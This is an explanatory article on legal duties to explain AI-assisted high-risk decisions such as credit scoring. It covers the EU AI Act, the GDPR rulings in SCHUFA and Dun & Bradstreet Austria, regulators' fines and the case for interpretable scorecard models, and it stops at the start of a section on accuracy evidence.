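# Transparency and explanation requirements for AI in high-risk decisions

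## What transparency and explanation requirements ask for

Transparency and explanation requirements are legal duties to provide information about AI systems that help decide important matters, such as who gets a loan, a job or a public benefit, or what illness a patient has. Some duties apply to the company that builds a system, and others to the organisation that uses it. The information may go to the person affected by the decision, to staff, to a regulator or to the public. The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, which lawmakers amended in July 2026, contains one of the most comprehensive sets of these duties.

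### One refused loan

Suppose a bank refuses a woman a €10,000 loan. A software company built the scoring model, the bank fed it her income, debts and payment history, and a loan officer signed off on the result. The bank could tell her only that an AI system took part. It could describe how the company built and tested the model, including the error rates and the results for different groups of borrowers. It could explain the model's general logic, for instance that it weighs existing debt against income and counts missed payments heavily. Or it could tell her that it refused the loan because her debts take up too much of her income and she missed two payments last year.

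The bank can meet any one of these requirements without meeting the others. It can tell the applicant that it used AI without giving her anything to dispute, and a long test report may not explain why the bank turned her down.

A rejected loan applicant needs the reasons for the decision so that she can spot a wrong entry in her file, contest the decision or change something before she applies again. The loan officer needs to know what the score means, how often it is wrong and for which applicants it is less reliable, in order to judge when to overrule it. A supervisor or auditor examines the model's behaviour across all applicants and needs the record of development and testing, because an explanation of one person's result reveals little about that behaviour. The public mostly needs to know which systems are in use and for what, especially when a public authority runs them.

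Regulators have begun to write guidance that calls for different levels of explanation for different audiences. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute of the Bank for International Settlements, reports advice from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors that auditors and supervisors will require fuller technical information than policyholders. Legal scholars have read the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, in a similar way. *Habemus a Right to an Explanation* (Nannini, 2024) describes Kaminski's account of a layered system, in which individuals receive meaningful information about automated decisions while regulators and outside experts get deeper access.

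### Transparency, explainability, interpretability

Transparency means disclosing that an AI system is in use, how its makers built and tested it, and how it reaches its outputs. All the disclosures in the loan case are examples of transparency. Explainability is a narrower term for the extent to which someone can tell a person why the system produced a particular output.

A model is interpretable if its form is simple enough for a person to follow directly how the inputs become the output. Suppose a lender uses a points card that gives 50 points for steady employment and 30 for low debt, takes off 25 for a missed payment, and approves applicants who score at least 60. Anyone can see that an applicant with all three features scores 55 and is rejected, but would have been approved without the missed payment. A complex model, such as a large neural network or a combination of hundreds of decision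 trees, is too complicated to follow this way, and people often call it a black box. To explain its output, a lender has to run a separate method afterwards, which produces a post hoc explanation. This may give each input a number for its share in the output (a feature attribution) or state a change in the inputs that would have changed the decision (a counterfactual explanation). Because the explanation comes from outside the model, it can be wrong about the model. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation describes what the model does.

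Official bodies define explainability differently, and Pérez-Cruz and colleagues find no commonly agreed definition. US regulatory agencies define it as "how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs", which concerns the system's inner workings. The OECD's AI principles focus on the people affected by an outcome, who should be able to understand how the system arrived at it from information that is easy to follow. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority defines explainability as the degree to which someone can understand a model's workings in non-technical terms. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also record that IBM uses "interpretability" for the inner workings and "explainability" for the reasons behind an output, so the US agencies' explainability is close to IBM's interpretability.

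The difference affects compliance. A bank whose engineers can trace how the model turns inputs into scores may well meet the American definition but fail the OECD's, because the woman who was refused a loan cannot follow the trace.

### When the EU AI Act treats a use as high-risk

The Act's heaviest duties apply to high-risk uses, where errors can seriously harm health, safety or rights. It divides these duties between the provider and the deployer. The provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system. In the loan case, the software company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. A bank that builds its own model and uses it under its own name is both.

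*Article 6*, as published by the European Commission, sets out two ways an AI system can be high-risk, one of which concerns products. The AI must be a safety component of a product, or itself a product, covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I, and those laws must require an outside body to assess the product before sale. This route applies to medical devices. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act and narrowed this route somewhat. A component that serves only convenience, efficiency or user assistance no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety. Lawmakers also stopped the Act from applying directly to machinery and told the Commission to write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028.

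The other path is Annex III, a list of uses. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, summarises the list as covering fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, by the consultancy usd, also names critical infrastructure, law enforcement and creditworthiness assessment, which covers the refused loan.

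A system listed in Annex III is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm because it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work that a person has already completed, looks for patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or only prepares an assessment. A tool that sorts uploaded payslips into folders could plausibly qualify for this exemption. However, Article 6 keeps every Annex III system that profiles people in the high-risk class, and this includes credit scoring, because scoring a person's likelihood of repayment is profiling.

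The provider makes this judgement itself. It must document its reasoning before the system goes on the market, register the system in an EU database and show the assessment to national authorities if they ask. Article 6 also required the European Commission to publish guidelines with practical examples by 2 February 2026. The Commission missed that date, and its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) went out for consultation in May.

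### Who owes what to whom

| Who owes it | To whom | What | Article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | National authorities and outside assessment bodies | Technical documentation that demonstrates compliance | 11 |
| Provider | Deployer | A system that records logs automatically | 12 |
| Provider | Deployer | Instructions for use, with accuracy, limits and known risks | 13 |
| Provider | The deployer's supervising staff | A design that lets people understand, intervene and override | 14 |
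| Deployer | Provider and authorities | Reports of risks and serious incidents | 26(5) |
| Deployer | Workers and their representatives | Notice before an employer uses the system at work | 26(7) |
| Deployer that is a public authority | EU database | Registration of its use | 26(8), 49 |
| Deployer | Affected person | Notice that a high-risk system makes the decision or assists in it | 26(11) |
| Deployer | Affected person who asks | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | 86 |

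The provider gives most of the technical information to the deployer and the authorities. The affected person, whom the decision concerns, gets only the last two items in the table, both from the deployer. These two requirements apply only to systems listed in Annex III, so a patient whose scan is analysed by a diagnostic system that is high-risk only as a medical device gets neither under the Act.

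The provider first draws up the technical documentation, before the system goes on the market, according to *High-risk AI systems*, a summary by the German network regulator, Bundesnetzagentur. Authorities and assessment bodies use it to judge whether the system meets the Act's requirements. The 2026 amendment lets small and medium-sized firms, and somewhat larger ones, supply the required elements on a simplified form.

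The instructions for use contain the information the loan officer needs. The European Commission's text of *Article 13* requires a system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's intended purpose, the accuracy the provider measured and what could lower it, the foreseeable risks, and the measures for human oversight. Some of the requirements closest to explanation are qualified. The provider must describe the system's performance for specific groups only "when appropriate", and its capacity to supply information that helps explain an output only "where applicable". Article 13 does not specify a type of model or a method of explanation. A company selling a complex credit model with no explanation tool could argue that the requirement about explaining outputs does not apply, but it would still have to show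 that a bank can interpret the scores.

Under the European Commission's text of *Article 26*, the bank must also assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it, follow the instructions for use, monitor the system, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk. Deployers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Six months is short for someone who learns late that a decision was wrong. A bank that complies with financial law on internal governance has met the monitoring duty, and it stores the logs with the records that financial law already requires.

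How an inspector would check these requirements is less settled. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) breaks them down into concrete checks of two kinds: controls, which cover procedures and safeguards, and tests, which measure how the system behaves. For technical robustness, five of the seven checks are tests. For human oversight, all seven are controls, such as confirming that a manual override exists and that the system keeps an audit trail. None of the seven measures whether a loan officer catches the model's mistakes, so a bank could pass them all even if its officers approved whatever the model recommended. The scheme is the researchers' own and is not binding.

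### When the duties apply

The duties in Articles 11 to 14 and Article 26 do not apply yet. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and most of the high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Days before that date, the amending regulation postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the classification rules, the requirements for systems and the duties of providers and deployers. These sections now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Lawmakers said they made the change because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

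If a provider lawfully put a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, the Act applies to it only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The same rule covers further units of the same type and model sold later. A credit model that a lender first uses in November 2027 and never redesigns could therefore stay outside these duties indefinitely. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, however old the system is.

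The affected person's right to an explanation, set out in Article 86, already applies on paper, from the Act's general date of 2 August 2026. The postponement covers only the three sections of Chapter III, and the right is in Chapter IX, according to the European Commission's text of *Article 86*, consolidated as of 27 July 2026. The unofficial edition at artificialintelligenceact.eu also gives 2 August 2026 for *Article 86* and the later dates for *Article 26*.

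The right probably has little force before December 2027, though the wording does not settle the point. It applies to decisions based on a high-risk system listed in Annex III, and the rule that makes those systems high-risk does not apply until that date. The exemption for older systems also supports this reading, because it limits the whole Act and not just Chapter III. A court could still hold that the list in Annex III is enough by itself to identify the systems.

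### Four positions on accountability

The Act does not say how a bank should account for a model that nobody can follow, and there are four competing positions on what it should do. The first is that whoever decides about a person's loan or job owes her reasons that she can check and contest. Advocates of interpretable models would allow only those models in high-risk uses, so that no one has to rely on a separate account of how the model works. Defenders of post hoc explanation would keep complex models for their performance and explain the outputs afterwards. Those who put testing first want proof that a system works and continued supervision once it is in use, whether or not anyone can explain its individual outputs. Regulators sometimes combine these positions. For example, the insurance supervisors' guidance that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues summarise suggests simple models in some cases,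 complex models with explanation tools in others, and guardrails with human oversight where explanation falls short. Much of the disagreement is factual and concerns whether interpretable models are less accurate, whether post hoc explanations are faithful, and whether explanations help the people who receive them to decide or contest better. There is also a moral disagreement, which test results will not resolve, about whether a person refused a loan has a claim to reasons even if the model judges applicants more accurately than the loan officer would.

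## The case for giving people reasons for decisions about them

Suppose the woman whom the bank refused a €10,000 loan never missed a payment, but a phone company recorded two unpaid bills under her name that belong to a previous tenant at her address. Data protection law lets her ask for the file the bank holds on her, but it may contain hundreds of entries, and she cannot tell which ones led to the refusal. If the bank tells her that it counted two missed payments against her, she can find the mistake quickly.

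Reasons also help when the file is correct. She may have missed the payments during a long hospital stay, which the model had no data on, and she can explain that to someone who can change the decision. If the refusal was sound, she can pay down her debts before she applies again and ignore factors that didn't affect the decision.

A borrower cannot tell from a model's error rate whether its decision about her was wrong. This limits the argument, made by those who put testing first, that a model with a low, well-documented error rate protects borrowers better than any letter of reasons. If a model wrongly refuses three in every hundred creditworthy applicants, those three get the same letter as everyone else it turns down. The bank could offer a human review on request without giving reasons, and this would catch some mistakes. But if the applicant's file wrongly lists two missed payments,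 the reviewer sees the same entries and has no cause to doubt them. Often only the applicant knows that an entry is wrong, and she will raise it only if she knows that it affected the decision.

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues more broadly in *The Right to Explanation* (2022) that people who live under powerful institutions have an interest in informed self-advocacy, which means being able to speak up for themselves to decision-makers and plan around the rules. They can do neither if the institution keeps its rules secret. On this view, a bank or a benefits office owes people reasons even when those reasons reveal no mistake. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the legal scholar Danielle Citron argued that automated systems in US public agencies were eroding the constitutional guarantees of notice and a hearing, since someone who learns only the outcome cannot prepare a defence.

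The argument is harder to make against private companies. A landlord or lender could traditionally turn somebody down without giving a reason, and it is not obvious why a computer's refusal should carry a heavier duty to explain than a manager's. Part of the answer is scale. Unlike a single manager's prejudice, a mistake in a credit score follows a person from one firm to the next, because many firms buy the same score.

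### The dispute over the GDPR

Lawyers argued for years about whether EU law already gave people a right to reasons for decisions about them. Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with that person, EU or national law authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on the contract or on consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

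That list does not include an explanation. Recital 71 mentions a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment", but it is in the regulation's non-binding preamble. Articles 13, 14 and 15 require companies to give people "meaningful information about the logic involved" in these decisions, as well as the decisions' significance and envisaged consequences.

In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation* (2017), Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi concluded that people had no right to have an individual decision explained. They pointed out that the regulation mentions such an explanation only in a recital, which is not binding, and that lawmakers left it out of the binding list of safeguards. They argued that Article 15 did not create the right either. It uses the same words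 as Articles 13 and 14, which generally apply before the company has decided anything, so the words could only refer to how the system works in general. The word "envisaged", which describes the consequences to be disclosed, also refers to the future. They found only a limited right to be informed, which they regretted, and proposed ways to strengthen the law.

Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied the same year in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*. They argued that the information must be meaningful to the person who receives it, who is seldom an engineer, and that she must be able to use it to exercise her rights. A general description is not enough if it leaves her unable to contest the decision. They also doubted that explaining a system can be sharply separated from explaining a decision. In the loan example, anyone who knows how the points card works and what the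 applicant put on her form can figure out why she scored 55.

Courts also disagreed about how much companies must disclose. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) reports that an Amsterdam appeal court required companies to disclose only the weights a system gives to factors across all cases, and that Austria's Federal Administrative Court took a similar view. An Advocate General, who advises the EU's highest court, wanted people to receive the reasons for their own result as well.

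### SCHUFA and the score as a decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) first had the chance to interpret Article 22 in December 2023, in *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (2023), according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). A lender had turned down a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA, a private German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held and to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but refused to name the factors or their weights, which it called trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

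SCHUFA knew how it had calculated the score but argued that it had decided nothing. If the CJEU had accepted this, OQ would have had nobody to ask for an explanation of the score. The lender had made a decision but, like most lenders in its position, would not have known how SCHUFA calculated it.

Article 22 applies only to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. The CJEU held that calculating a score can itself be such a decision when a third party "draws strongly" on the result. The German court had found that a bank refuses the loan in almost every case where the score is too low. The ruling concerns more than access to information, because Article 22 prohibits such decisions in principle, whether or not anyone complains, unless an exception applies. The CJEU left the German court to examine whether Germany's own law on scoring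 could provide an exception.

The judgment does not specify how heavily a lender must rely on a score to be covered. A lender that rejects nearly everyone below a certain score is clearly covered. Coverage is less clear if the lender's officers overrule a third of the low scores, and applicants could then lose their GDPR right to an explanation even though the score strongly influenced the outcome.

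### Dun & Bradstreet and a ten-euro phone contract

On 27 February 2025, the CJEU ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on what a scoring company has to explain. An Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet indicated that she was not creditworthy enough.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency went to court, arguing that trade secrecy meant it didn't have to disclose more. It had given CK a score and told her that it weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court found that this was not enough for her to understand how the agency had arrived at the score. The ruling became final, but the agency provided nothing new. The City of Vienna, which was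 responsible for enforcing the ruling, still decided that the agency had done enough, so CK sued again.

The Vienna court that heard this second case appointed an expert to work out what the agency owed her. The expert's list included:

- the personal data that went into each factor;
- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value that the agency had assigned to CK for each factor;
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value.

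The expert also wanted the agency to disclose other people's scores from the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check all this. The court had grounds for suspicion, because the information CK had received showed a very good credit standing, yet she had been refused on the basis of an assessment that she could not afford €10 a month.

The CJEU first examined the phrase "meaningful information", which differs in sense across the language versions. Some stress that the information must be useful or relevant, others that it must be important, and the English and German can also mean that it must be easy to understand. The court treated these meanings as complementary. It then considered the purpose of the right, which in automated decisions is mainly to let people express their view and contest the outcome. People can do this properly only if they understand the reasons for the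 decision. The court concluded that Article 15(1)(h) contains "a genuine right to an explanation", covering both how the mechanism works and the result it produced.

The company must therefore explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, concisely and in plain language, even if the calculation is complex. She must be able to understand which of her data it used. A formula, an algorithm or a detailed account of every step is not enough, because none of these is concise and intelligible. So most of the expert's list would have been a poor explanation by itself, even if it was complete.

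The CJEU also suggested that a national court could find it sufficient for the agency to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, though the CJEU did not require that form or specify which changes to report. If the agency told CK that she would have passed at a different age, she would learn something about the model but could not act on it, except perhaps by alleging discrimination.

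The GDPR requires the agency to explain the score actually used in CK's case, so a plausible explanation of a score that nobody used is not enough. If the agency gave the phone company a different profile from the one it showed her, she can demand the one the company received under the general right of access to her data. The agency must also explain why the two results differ.

The judges held that CK has no automatic right to see everything, but that the agency cannot refuse access simply by claiming trade secrecy. The agency must give the information it considers protected to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests in the case and decides how much CK may see. Disclosure may be full or partial, but the balancing should not leave CK with nothing. The same procedure applies when the explanation would reveal other people's data, such as the comparison scores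 that the expert wanted. The CJEU also held that EU law does not let a country settle this balance in advance, as Austria had done with a rule that normally denied access when it would compromise a business secret. The section on how disclosure conflicts with trade secrets, privacy and security covers other such disputes.

Selbst and Powles came closer to this result than Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi did. The CJEU judged the information by what it enables a person to do, and used Recital 71 to interpret the binding text. But the right covers only decisions under Article 22, so it does not apply when a human genuinely decides. The CJEU's press summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), also notes that the CJEU does not settle the underlying dispute. The Vienna court had to determine what the agency still owed CK, more than five years after she had won a final ruling.

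### Fines for unexplained refusals

Two German authorities have enforced the right to an explanation with fines, both over credit cards. In May 2023 the Berlin data protection authority fined Deutsche Kreditbank €300,000, according to Enforcement Tracker. The bank's system had rejected a customer with a good credit history and a high income, and he asked why. IAPP's *Berlin DPA fines bank over automated decision-making* quotes the Berlin commissioner, Meike Kamp, as saying that companies must justify automated decisions "in a valid and comprehensible manner".

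Hamburg's data protection authority, the HmbBfDI, announced a larger fine of €492,000 against an unnamed financial company in its *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025). The company had automatically rejected several customers with good credit. When they asked for reasons, its answers were too general for them to understand the decisions, according to the authority's annual report, *Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz 2025*. The company accepted the fine. The report describes two separate duties. A company must explain the system's decision criteria when it collects the data, and if a rejected applicant asks, it must also tell her which factors were decisive in her own case.

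The company and the authority then worked out wording that made refusals understandable while protecting the company's legitimate secrets. This is only one case, but it weakens the claim that lenders must choose between giving useful explanations and keeping their models confidential. In an argument similar to Vredenburgh's, the HmbBfDI also wrote that people should not become the objects of opaque IT systems and should be able to assert their rights against whoever processes their data.

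Both fines are small compared with the GDPR's maximum for such violations, which is €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A fine does not give the rejected customers a card, but it can make sending vague form letters more expensive for other lenders.

### Three rights in EU law

Since 20 November 2026, borrowers have had a third right in addition to those in the GDPR and the AI Act. It comes from Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive, European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), and applies when a lender uses automated processing to assess whether they can repay. The directive takes effect through national laws, which member states had to adopt by November 2025 and apply a year later, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2023/2225* (2023). Austria, for example, is implementing it through a new Consumer Credit Act,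 according to the retail association Handelsverband's *EU-Verbraucherkreditrichtlinie* (2026).

| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | AI Act, Article 86 | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | A deployer's decision based on the output of a high-risk system in Annex III, with such effects, which the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights | A consumer credit assessment that involves automated processing of personal data |
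| If a human decides | Usually no right, unless the human draws strongly on a score | The right still applies | The right still applies |
| What the person can demand | The procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and the significance and envisaged consequences | The system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision | An explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effects on the decision; a chance to give her view; a review |
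| Exceptions | Limits that protect trade secrets or other people's data; restrictions in EU or national law | Critical infrastructure; exceptions in EU or national law; cases where other EU law already provides the right | None in the article itself |
| Start | May 2018 | August 2026, probably with little force before December 2027 | 20 November 2026 |

The credit right is the easiest to trigger. It applies to the woman in the loan example if automated processing was involved, even if the model did not decide alone and the loan officer did not rely heavily on it. The right covers a simple points card as well as a neural network. The lender must tell her about the right. If it rejects her, it must also inform her without delay and, where this applies, tell her that the assessment was automated and how to contest the decision. CK would gain little from this right, since an ordinary monthly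 phone contract is not a credit agreement.

Article 86 of the AI Act may add nothing to the rights of an ordinary consumer borrower. Its third paragraph limits the right to an explanation to cases where EU law does not already provide it. Górski concludes that the Consumer Credit Directive therefore displaces Article 86 in credit scoring. The law firm Clyde & Co, in *Lessons from Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information's €492,000 Fine* (2025), is more cautious about the overlap with the GDPR, noting that Article 86 also covers decisions that are not solely automated and that explaining the system's role in the procedure goes beyond what the GDPR requires.

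Article 86 applies "only to the extent that" other law does not provide the right. This wording supports a partial exclusion, so one has to compare the rights case by case. For a consumer loan, Article 86 adds little to the directive. But the directive does not cover mortgages, or loans that a self-employed person takes out for her business. If a bank employee decides on one of these with the help of a score, the GDPR may not apply either, and Article 86 could then provide the only right to an explanation.

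The same is true outside credit. A recruiter who reads an AI system's ranking and then chooses whom to interview has probably made a human decision under the GDPR, so only Article 86 of the AI Act would entitle the rejected candidate to an explanation. As long as that article has little practical force, EU law gives people who are refused consumer credit a stronger claim to reasons than rejected job applicants.

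None of the three texts specifies how detailed the explanation must be. The directive uses the GDPR's word "logic", so courts will probably interpret it using *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, a commentary from the Swiss banking-law centre CDBF, suggests that the judgment could also guide the interpretation of Article 86.

### General rights outside the EU

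Switzerland has a close equivalent of the GDPR right. People there can ask for the logic behind an automated individual decision, and the CDBF expects Swiss law to follow the CJEU's interpretation in principle.

The United Kingdom has moved away from the EU model. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets organisations make significant decisions without meaningful human involvement on most lawful grounds, but keeps strict conditions for sensitive data such as health records. These rules took effect in February 2026. Organisations must still give people information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* does not bind British courts, though they may take it into account.

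In September 2025, California officials approved privacy regulations that include rules on automated decisions, which businesses must follow from 1 January 2027. The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in areas such as lending, housing, employment and healthcare. If a consumer asks, a business must explain the technology's purpose and logic and the outcome for that consumer. Federal law also requires lenders to give reasons for refusing credit.

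Quebec's private-sector privacy law is unusually specific about what an explanation must contain. Since September 2023, anyone subject to an exclusively automated decision can ask the business for the personal information it used, the reasons for the decision, and the main factors and parameters behind it. They can also give their observations to an employee who can review the decision. Unlike the GDPR, the law applies even if the decision has no significant effect.

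Since March 2024, South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act has given people a right to an explanation of fully automated decisions and, in some cases, a right to refuse those that significantly affect their rights or duties. The AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, adds that affected people should be able to get a clear and meaningful explanation of the main criteria behind an AI system's result, so far as this is technically and reasonably possible. That qualification could matter a good deal for complex models, whereas the CJEU does not accept complexity as an excuse.

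### Explanation or justification

A person can receive an accurate explanation and still not know whether the decision was legitimate. Górski argues that the technical explanations lenders produce to comply with the law are therefore a "regulatory fiction". They formally meet the requirement but do not help the borrower act.

Górski's argument draws on an old distinction in philosophy between how someone arrives at a conclusion and how they justify it. A judge has to set out the facts, the applicable law and an argument that connects them, but she doesn't have to describe the brain activity or moods that led to her ruling. In Górski's view, explanation tools describe how a decision was produced without justifying it. A borrower might learn that her age of 55 contributed 40% to the rejection, but not whether the bank was entitled to count her age at all. He would require the bank to give her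 the relevant facts, the legal and contractual rules and the reasoning that links them to the refusal. The bank should not be able to justify the refusal just by citing a score, as a judge cannot justify a ruling just by citing an expert witness's conclusion.

Górski is right that numbers and weights are poor reasons, but in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, which his paper does not discuss, the CJEU had already ruled out much of what he criticizes. Under that ruling, a lender that sends out a formula has not given an explanation. His evidence about how people respond to explanation tools comes largely from lawyers, including tax lawyers, who found the output alien to the way they work, so loan applicants may react differently.

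His stronger point is that the judgment sets no standard for which principles are acceptable. A lender could explain, truthfully and plainly, that it refused a woman because of what her friends post on a social network. That would describe the principles actually applied without making them acceptable. Credit law already supplies part of the missing standard. The European Parliament and Council's directive requires lenders to assess borrowers on relevant and accurate financial information, and prohibits them from using social networks as a source or including sensitive data such as health or ethnic origin. A borrower who knows the factors behind a decision can therefore check them against what the law allows, and can raise a complaint through the review that the directive guarantees.

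A justification can mislead people if it does not explain how the model reached its decision. A bank could write a persuasive letter about a borrower's debts when the model had in fact marked her down for her address. The letter would pass as a legal argument, and she would contest the wrong thing. We accept a judge's stated reasons partly because a higher court can test whether they support the ruling, and because the judge is expected to apply them in the next case. Neither check applies to the model, which may approve the next applicant with exactly the same debts. Górski suggests that large language models could draft the justifications, but acknowledges that these models can present false information as fact. He proposes adding a layer of logical rules that express expert knowledge of how the scoring system works.

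The borrower therefore needs to know what actually counted against her and why the bank was allowed to consider it. Lawyers and loan officers can explain why it was allowed, but the information about what counted against her has to come from the model. With the points card, the bank can read that information directly.

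## The case for using only models whose workings people can follow

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that organisations should make high-stakes decisions with interpretable models, such as the points card, instead of using complex models and explaining them afterwards. She writes that she has yet to find a high-stakes application that needs a black box.

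### Rudin's argument

Rudin writes that explanations "must be wrong". A post hoc explanation, as she uses the term, is a second, simpler model that imitates the original. If a bank's simple model gave the same output as its complex one for every applicant, the bank could drop the complex one. Otherwise, the simple model is wrong about some applicants (one in ten, if the two models agree 90% of the time), and the bank may not know which.

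Even an explanation that matches a model's outputs may misdescribe how the model reached them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model of the scores, with race as one of its inputs, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race at all, and that race may only appear to matter because it is correlated with age and criminal history in the data. She would call models like ProPublica's "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations.

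Rudin also has practical objections to black boxes. A judge who can see what goes into a score can adjust for what it leaves out. COMPAS doesn't account for the seriousness of the current offence, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. COMPAS also needs more than 130 entries per person. If staff mistype 1% of entries at random, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one error.

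The claim that explanations must be wrong is strongest against explanations that imitate a whole model. A lender can truthfully tell an applicant that she would have qualified with €1,000 less debt, because it can check this by running the model again with the lower figure. Rudin objects that the smallest change that reverses a decision may differ from person to person, and that knowing this change doesn't show how to weigh facts outside the model. The lender's statement is still true, though these limits make it incomplete.

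### Four ways to keep a model readable

Rudin defines an interpretable model as one whose form is limited so that people can read it, and what counts as readable depends on the field. The simplest type is the scorecard, such as the points card. People have written scorecards by hand since at least 1928, when one predicted parole violations. Programs can now choose the factors and the points. One such program, RiskSLIM, allows only whole-number points from −10 to 10 and penalises every factor it includes, so it keeps only factors that improve the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty.

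A short decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a prediction. A rule list is similar, but its rules apply in order. Rudin gives a list that a program called CORELS derived from court data in Broward County, Florida. It predicts a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. The list's error rates on the Florida data are similar to those of COMPAS.

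A generalised additive model replaces the fixed points with curves. For a loan, it can take this form:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₖ(xₖ)

Here p is the probability of default, β₀ is a starting value, and each x is an input such as income or account age. Each f is a curve that the computer learns from past loans. To score an applicant, the lender reads the height of each curve at her value and adds the heights. *Intelligible Models for Classification and Regression* (2012) calls the curves shape functions and notes that they make the model more accurate than a simple linear one. Each input's effect doesn't depend on the others, so a person can study the curves one at a time, but the basic form misses combined effects, for instance if high card debt is riskier for people with irregular income. Some versions add terms for selected pairs of inputs.

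A monotonic constraint forces the predicted risk to move in only one direction as an input rises. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*, show how to build one into an additive model. One input is an outside risk estimate, and higher values mean a safer borrower. The model adds 0.782 risk points if the estimate is below 64, 0.748 if it is below 71, 0.595 if it is below 76 and 0.768 if it is below 81. It then subtracts 1.094 for everyone with a recorded estimate. A borrower with an estimate of 73 gets 0.595 + 0.768 − 1.094 = 0.269 points, and one with an estimate of 33 gets all four additions, for a total of 1.799. The training procedure doesn't allow negative values for the four additions, so a lower estimate can never make a borrower look safer.

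Lenders can put the same constraint on a model that combines hundreds of decision trees. The model then behaves more sensibly, but nobody can follow it from start to finish.

### A refused loan on a scorecard

Suppose the bank uses a scorecard for the woman's loan application. Every applicant starts at 420 points, and the bank approves those who total 600 or more. Credit utilisation is the share of her credit limit that she already uses.

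| Factor | Points earned | Maximum | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit utilisation | 20 | 90 | 70 |
| Account age | 25 | 60 | 35 |
| Payment record | 80 | 110 | 30 |
| Debt against income | 40 | 50 | 10 |

She earns 165 points, which brings her to 585, and the bank refuses the loan. The reasons, in order of shortfall, are that she uses too much of her available credit, her accounts are too new, her payment record has flaws, and her debts are slightly high for her income. Anyone with the scorecard and her file can check these results, and can also work out that she would reach 600 and get the loan if she paid down her credit cards enough to earn 35 points for utilisation instead of 20.

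She could also gain the 15 points from account age, but only by waiting. Reducing her debt relative to her income wouldn't be enough, because that would gain her at most 10 points.

The order of the reasons depends on what the bank compares the applicant with. If approved applicants typically earn 40 points for utilisation and 55 for account age, she is 20 points behind on utilisation and 30 behind on account age, so account age becomes the first reason. The bank still has to choose how to present its reasons, even though the scorecard is completely transparent.

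Lenders can apply the same method of counting points below the maximum to neural networks. *Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning Credit Risk Model Interpretability* (2021) reports that, with this method, unconstrained networks gave consumers nonsensical reasons, which could harm anyone who acted on them. Networks with monotonic constraints gave logical reasons that people could use.

### The early evidence on accuracy

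Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models are necessarily less accurate. Her claim mainly concerns structured data with meaningful inputs, such as a table with one row per loan applicant and columns for income and debts. Researchers often measure accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen person who defaulted as riskier than a randomly chosen person who did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

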